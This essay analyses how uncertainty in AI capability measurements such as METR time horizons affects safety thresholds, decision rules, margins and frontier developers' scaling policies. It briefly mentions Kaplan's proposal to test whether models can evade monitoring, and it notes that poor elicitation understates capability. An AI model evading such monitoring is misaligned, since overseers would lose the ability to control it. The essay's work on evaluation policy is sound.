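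The choice of text also introduces a milder form of sampling error. OpenAI measured loss on its own code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, objected that newer models train more on code, which could make general progress look faster than it is. His objection resembles the worry that a task suite may happen to suit AI models. Ivanov checked it by measuring loss on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all published after the models' training data ended, and the main result hardly changed. The choice of text thus seems to matter less for loss than the choice of tasks does for a time horizon, at least among open models.

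### A precise number or a relevant one

Two errors lie between a trigger and the capability that a policy cares about. Suppose that capability is *X*, the trigger uses a quantity *Q*, and *X* rises by *k* for each unit of *Q*. If the errors are independent, the variance of the resulting estimate of *X* is

*k*² × Var(measurement of *Q*) + Var(*X* at a given *Q*)

Training loss can be measured very precisely, but it is a poor guide to capability. OpenAI can report its loss to three decimal places, yet models that differ by 0.002 can be 22 index points apart. A time horizon has a large measurement error because the task suite is small. It is probably a better guide to dangerous capability than loss, since completing long tasks is closer to what people fear from autonomous AI than predicting the next word. It is still imperfect, as the gap between biology question sets and laboratory work shows.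 A developer can reduce the measurement error in a time horizon by building more tasks, but measuring loss on more text won't make it a better guide to capability.

In response, Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability index would flag o3, but it would also reintroduce the error from the choice of tasks. A limit on loss alone would soon have the same problem. To hold capability steady as methods after pretraining improve, the lowest permitted loss would have to rise every year, and calculating each increase requires benchmark scores like the ones Ivanov used.

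## Safety margins and decision rules under uncertainty

A developer can't avoid uncertain capability levels by choosing a different trigger, because even a limit on loss has to be updated using benchmark scores as training methods improve. A policy with an absolute threshold has to specify what happens when the interval around a model's level includes the threshold. For example, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which includes an eight-hour threshold (480 minutes), although the estimate of 320 minutes is well below it.

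### Three decision rules

The simplest rule is to act on the central estimate. Under an eight-hour threshold, Opus 4.5 would then need no new safeguards. Factories use a similar rule when they approve a production process only if its measured precision exceeds a limit. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that a process whose true precision is exactly at the limit passes about half the time, and that a larger sample doesn't change this. AI developers also use the same suite for one model after another, so if the suite understates every level by one doubling, they will add safeguards too late at every threshold they check with it.

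A more cautious rule is to act on the upper end of the interval. Opus 4.5 would then need the safeguards, since 729 minutes is more than 480. Industrial inspectors similarly use a *guard band*, a range next to the limit where they reject a part because the measurement isn't precise enough to accept it. A larger sample allows a narrower guard band, with the width shrinking by the square root of the sample size. For a task suite, the sample size is the number of independent task families, since extra attempts at the same tasks barely narrow the interval.

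The third rule weighs the costs of the two possible mistakes. It starts from the probability *P* that the model is really over the threshold, much as *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) replaces a pass mark with the probability that the true value is on the wrong side of it. Let *C*_late be the cost of leaving a dangerous model without safeguards and *C*_unneeded the cost of safeguards that the model didn't need. Acting has the lower expected cost if

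*P* × *C*_late > (1 − *P*) × *C*_unneeded

If the upper half of the interval for Opus 4.5 follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, *P* is about 17%. The safeguards are then worthwhile if being late is more than about five times as bad as acting unnecessarily.

The first two rules are special cases of this one. Acting on the central estimate makes sense if both mistakes are equally costly. Acting on the upper end of a 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance that the true level is higher still, makes sense if being late is 39 times as costly. (Both statements treat the interval as a probability distribution, which ignores anything evaluators knew before the test.)

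The next table compares the rules for an eight-hour threshold and a suite as precise as METR's was for Opus 4.5.

| Rule | Measured horizon at which the developer acts | Safeguards too late: chance for a model truly at 8 hours | Safeguards not needed: chance for a model truly at 4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central estimate | 8 h | 50% | 5% |
| Expected cost, if being late is nine times as costly | 4 h 40 min | 10% | 36% |
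| Upper end of the 95% interval | 3 h 31 min | 2.5% | 62% |

Moving the action point makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely. Whether 62% is tolerable depends on the safeguard. A filter that blocks a narrow range of requests does little harm if the model turns out not to need it, while halting a training run unnecessarily does a great deal. One threshold can therefore sensibly have several action points, for example with monitoring starting at a measured 3.5 hours and a halt only near eight.

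Some engineers report a third result besides pass and fail. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting objects with laser sensors, a system passes if its whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is beyond it. Otherwise the result is "not determined", which the paper warns "can hide an exceeded limit". Opus 4.5 would get this result for any threshold between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. A policy that requires safeguards only once a model is proven to have crossed the threshold treats this result as a pass. Anthropic's 2025 rule treated it as a failure, because it applied safeguards when the company couldn't rule a capability out.

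The same paper points out that the error rate applies to each result separately. A developer that checks five thresholds and wants at most a 2.5% chance of missing any crossing can allow only a 0.5% chance for each. That would raise the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 2.3 times the estimate to about 3 times.

### A margin that combines level and trend

Using the upper end of the interval accounts for uncertainty about a model's capability only on the day of the test. Models keep improving before the next test and while engineers build the safeguards. The formula below illustrates how to allow for improvement during both periods. It does not come from any developer's policy.

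Measure everything in doublings. Let *M* be the measured level of the developer's best model, *T* the threshold, *u* the distance from the estimate to the upper end of the interval, and *D* the doubling time. Suppose a test finds the model just short of the point at which the developer would act. Nothing happens until the next test, *t*_test days later, and the safeguards are ready *t*_install days after that. In the meantime the best model gains (*t*_test + *t*_install)/*D* doublings. Since it may have started as high as *M* + *u*, it stays below the threshold only if

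*M* + *u* + (*t*_test + *t*_install)/*D* ≤ *T*

The developer therefore has to act once the distance from *M* to *T* shrinks to

margin = *u* + (*t*_test + *t*_install)/*D*

For Opus 4.5, *u* is 1.19. With 90 days between tests, 60 days to install safeguards and a doubling time of 131 days, the margin is 1.19 + 150/131, or about 2.3 doublings. Action then starts at about one fifth of the threshold, or 95 minutes if the threshold is eight hours.

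Faster progress widens the margin. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates tenfold growth a year from METR's January 2026 figures, or one doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the margin is about 2.6 doublings and action starts at one sixth of the threshold, or 81 minutes. The post forecasts slower growth once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. With one doubling every 196 days, action would start at about a quarter of the threshold.

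On METR's January figures, the first model above 95 minutes was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, the first model that METR measured above eight hours, came about ten months later. The rule would therefore have given about as much warning as intended, since 2.3 doublings at 131 days each also take about ten months, although METR's suite didn't exist in its current form at the time. The rule would also have required ten months of safeguards on models such as GPT-5 that may not have needed them.

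Halving either *u* or the delay, from 150 days to 75, would shrink the margin and move the action point from one fifth of the threshold to about 30% of it. Halving *u* takes about four times as many independent task families, which for METR would mean more than 200 new ones. Preparing safeguards in advance would probably cost a developer less than building 200 families of long tasks would cost anyone. A developer that also holds back every new model until it has tested the model and installed any safeguards can drop the second term, which is nearly half of the margin, and wait until 44% of the threshold.

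The formula is too optimistic in some ways. It combines a pessimistic capability level with an average growth rate, but capability rises in jumps as new models are released. Opus 4.6 measured 1.2 doublings above Opus 4.5 after two and a half months, about twice what the trend predicted. The uncertainty interval also widens near the top of a task suite. For Opus 4.6, the upper end was more than two doublings above the estimate, which would put the action point at a tenth of the threshold or lower. The formula also needs a scale in doublings, which biological thresholds don't have. For those thresholds, a developer can still estimate how much a model might improve before the next assessment, but only by judgment.

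### Margins in current policies

Google's alert thresholds follow the same reasoning without giving numbers. They are meant to give a warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer too small.

The European code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires developers who sign it to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The code does not set the size of any margin, but developers must explain theirs to the EU's AI Office. They must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and may give a range or a probability distribution. The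 requirement about past accuracy may be the most useful, because a developer that has underestimated its models before should widen its margin even if its latest interval is narrow.

Anthropic once used a numerical buffer, a factor of six in effective compute. In September 2024, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argued for a larger buffer at the higher safety levels and for requiring developers to prove that a model is safe. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the number, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine a precise buffer size. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how much more capable a model might become with further training.

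The old factor of six looks reasonable in hindsight. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's later example, it takes just under ten months to grow sixfold, about as long as the margin of 2.3 doublings lasts. Anthropic was right that it couldn't justify choosing six over five or eight. But an informal estimate also implies some buffer, which outsiders can't check unless it is written down.

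### Reducing the error itself

A developer that chooses its tasks after seeing the results may, even unintentionally, choose those that put its model on the convenient side of a threshold. Fixing the suite in advance prevents this, but the suite may be out of date by the time the model is tested. Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. A developer can avoid much of this conflict by fixing the rule for selecting tasks instead of the list. It would define a pool of possible tasks, draw from it at random and add to it by a published procedure. Unlike METR's, its confidence interval would then describe draws from a known population.

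When an evaluation suite changes, evaluators need to keep the old and new scales comparable. Exam boards have the same problem every year, and one solution is to repeat some questions from an earlier exam. Suppose the repeated questions have an average difficulty of 2 on the old scale, but a separate analysis of the new exam puts them at 1.5. Because the questions are the same, the new scale must be half a unit too low, so the board adds 0.5 to every difficulty and every candidate's ability on that scale. If the repeated questions' difficulties are more spread out on one scale than on the other, the board also has to stretch or compress the new scale.

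AI evaluators can also link two suites by giving both to the same models. Exam boards can't easily do this with students, who remember questions and keep learning, whereas a model stays the same between tests. But the older models must still be available to run, and METR retested only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because some were no longer public and others would have needed a different scaffold.

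For the five most recent models with published results on both suites, horizons were on average 1.23 times as long on the new suite as on the old one. Eight hours on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 9.8 hours on the new one. A policy that kept its eight-hour threshold without converting it would have become stricter, because eight hours on the new suite corresponds to about 6.5 hours on the old one.

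Linking preserves any error in the old suite. That is fine if the policy's writers chose the threshold by looking at what models with a given score on the old suite could do, because the threshold then contains the same error. If they chose eight hours because of what a model that can do eight hours of work could do in the world, linking keeps new measurements consistent with old ones but doesn't correct the error.

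Repeated tasks also have to stay secret, as most of METR's do. If developers train on them, newer models will pass more of them, and a scale that depends on those tasks will overstate the newer models' levels. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults, so an independent evaluator should ideally hold them and let a few reviewers inspect them.

Reporting a model's level on several suites would show how much the measured level depends on the choice of suite. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours on METR's suite and almost 38 hours on WeirdML, a gap of about 1.7 doublings. That gap is larger than the 1.19 doublings in the margin example, so the upper end of an interval from one suite accounts for only part of the uncertainty.

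A policy should then specify beforehand how to combine the results, or a developer can pick the most convenient result. Suppose the policy requires safeguards if a model measures above the threshold on any of four suites, each as precise as in the table of decision rules. If the suites' errors are independent, the policy would miss a model truly at eight hours one time in 16, and would put unneeded safeguards on a model truly at four hours about 18% of the time. Both error rates are lower than those of the expected-cost rule with a single suite. Real suites probably share some errors, so the actual gain would be smaller.

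### From fixed levels to risk reports

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

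Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty made that case weak. It also gave reasons that have little to do with measurement, including slow government action and higher-level safeguards that no company could achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that concluded the strictest security standard is "currently not possible".

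Anthropic's new policy keeps its thresholds but relies mainly on Risk Reports, and later versions have the same structure. In each report, the company describes how its models could cause a catastrophe, its evidence about their capabilities, and its safeguards. It then judges how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the company must disclose where its practice differed from the previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision.

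Critics reply that judgment is easier to bend than a rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic decides whether its own argument for safety is strong, and that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. The old levels were supposed to constrain the company, or at least force it to admit that it had broken a commitment. Mowshowitz also objects that the new policy sets no condition that a model must meet before release, and that three to six months between reports is a long time when new models appear every two months. Anthropic promises to publish an updated analysis with any significantly more capable model, but a bad analysis doesn't block the release.

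CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, makes a similar argument for the European code's risk tiers. Developers choose their own tiers but must define them in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release.

In a second post, Mowshowitz quotes one critic, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as calling the old policy "obviously unworkable" while insisting that Anthropic should answer for breaking a promise. Habryka recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who defended the revision, conceded that the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be, but wrote that the new commitments still have some force because outsiders can verify more of them.

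A stronger argument for the revision is that a company can also bend rules when it measures capabilities. GovAI notes that under the old policy, declaring a higher threshold crossed would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The wider the uncertainty interval around a measured capability level, the easier it is to act on such an incentive without saying anything false. GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. But it also worries that Anthropic still evaluates its own work, since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

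Anthropic's own account suggests that uncertainty wasn't the decisive problem. When the company couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the lower biological threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, and considers the cost reasonable. The ambiguity hurt its efforts to convince others far more than its ability to decide. The difference at the higher levels was that the safeguards cost more. By the expected-cost rule, a company that would install a cheap filter at a 2.5% chance of danger may want much stronger evidence before it stops training models. That position can be defensible, but a company that takes it should publish the probability at which it would act.

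A policy can also combine a rule with judgment. Experts decide what the evidence shows, and the rule specifies in advance what happens if they can't tell. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this, and its default for unclear cases is the part most worth restoring.

### Why keep absolute thresholds at all?

The strongest defense of absolute thresholds is that harm depends on what a model can do. If an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's network, the damage is the same whether the model is slightly or far better than its predecessor, and whether or not rivals sell something similar. Relative comparisons and growth rates are easier to measure, but neither determines how much damage a model could cause.

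*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a problem with judging models only by their marginal risk, as developers increasingly do. Developers measure this risk from different baselines, and if the baseline shifts as models improve, total risk can keep rising while each increase looks acceptable. Mature safety-critical industries usually work with predefined criteria and a stable baseline.

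The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds as a compromise between thresholds based on training compute and thresholds based on risk. Capability is more closely linked to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than risk, which requires estimating the probability and size of a disaster. Setting the thresholds in advance also gives developers time to prepare and gives outsiders a standard to hold them to. The Forum concedes that capability alone doesn't account for how people will use a model.

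Kasirzadeh adds that several models, each below a threshold, might be dangerous in combination. Defenses also change, so a model that can break into today's networks may fail against next year's. These are good reasons to revise a threshold periodically and explain each revision, but not to replace it with a comparison between models, which also leaves out combined risks and changing defenses.

Task sampling may not deserve so much attention. Kasirzadeh distinguishes the *reliability* of a measurement (its consistency) from its *validity* (whether it reflects what matters for the policy). A different draw of tasks might change a horizon by a factor of two or so, but the gap between a benchmark and real work can be much larger, as with the factor of 33 that Naam estimated for OpenAI's staff.

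The direction of an error matters more to a threshold than its size. Naam's gap makes models look more capable at real work than they are, and so do biology question sets that give credit for knowledge novices can't use. Such errors mostly lead to unneeded safeguards. Poor elicitation always makes a model look weaker than it is, so safeguards come too late. An unlucky draw of tasks can have the same effect. A margin against late safeguards should therefore cover elicitation and sampling first. GPT-4o's horizon differed by a factor of 1.5 between two sets of test software. If users could improve a new model by the same factor after release, the margin in the example would grow from 2.3 doublings to 2.9, and action would start at less than one seventh of the threshold.

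A test suite can also understate the danger if it contains nothing like the ability that matters. No safety margin expressed in doublings helps in that case, because the measured level has little to do with the danger. Tests for biological thresholds resemble the real activity least, so a developer who can afford either 200 more questions or one realistic trial should probably run the trial. Tests for thresholds set in hours of software work are closer to the real activity, so more independent task families are a better investment there.
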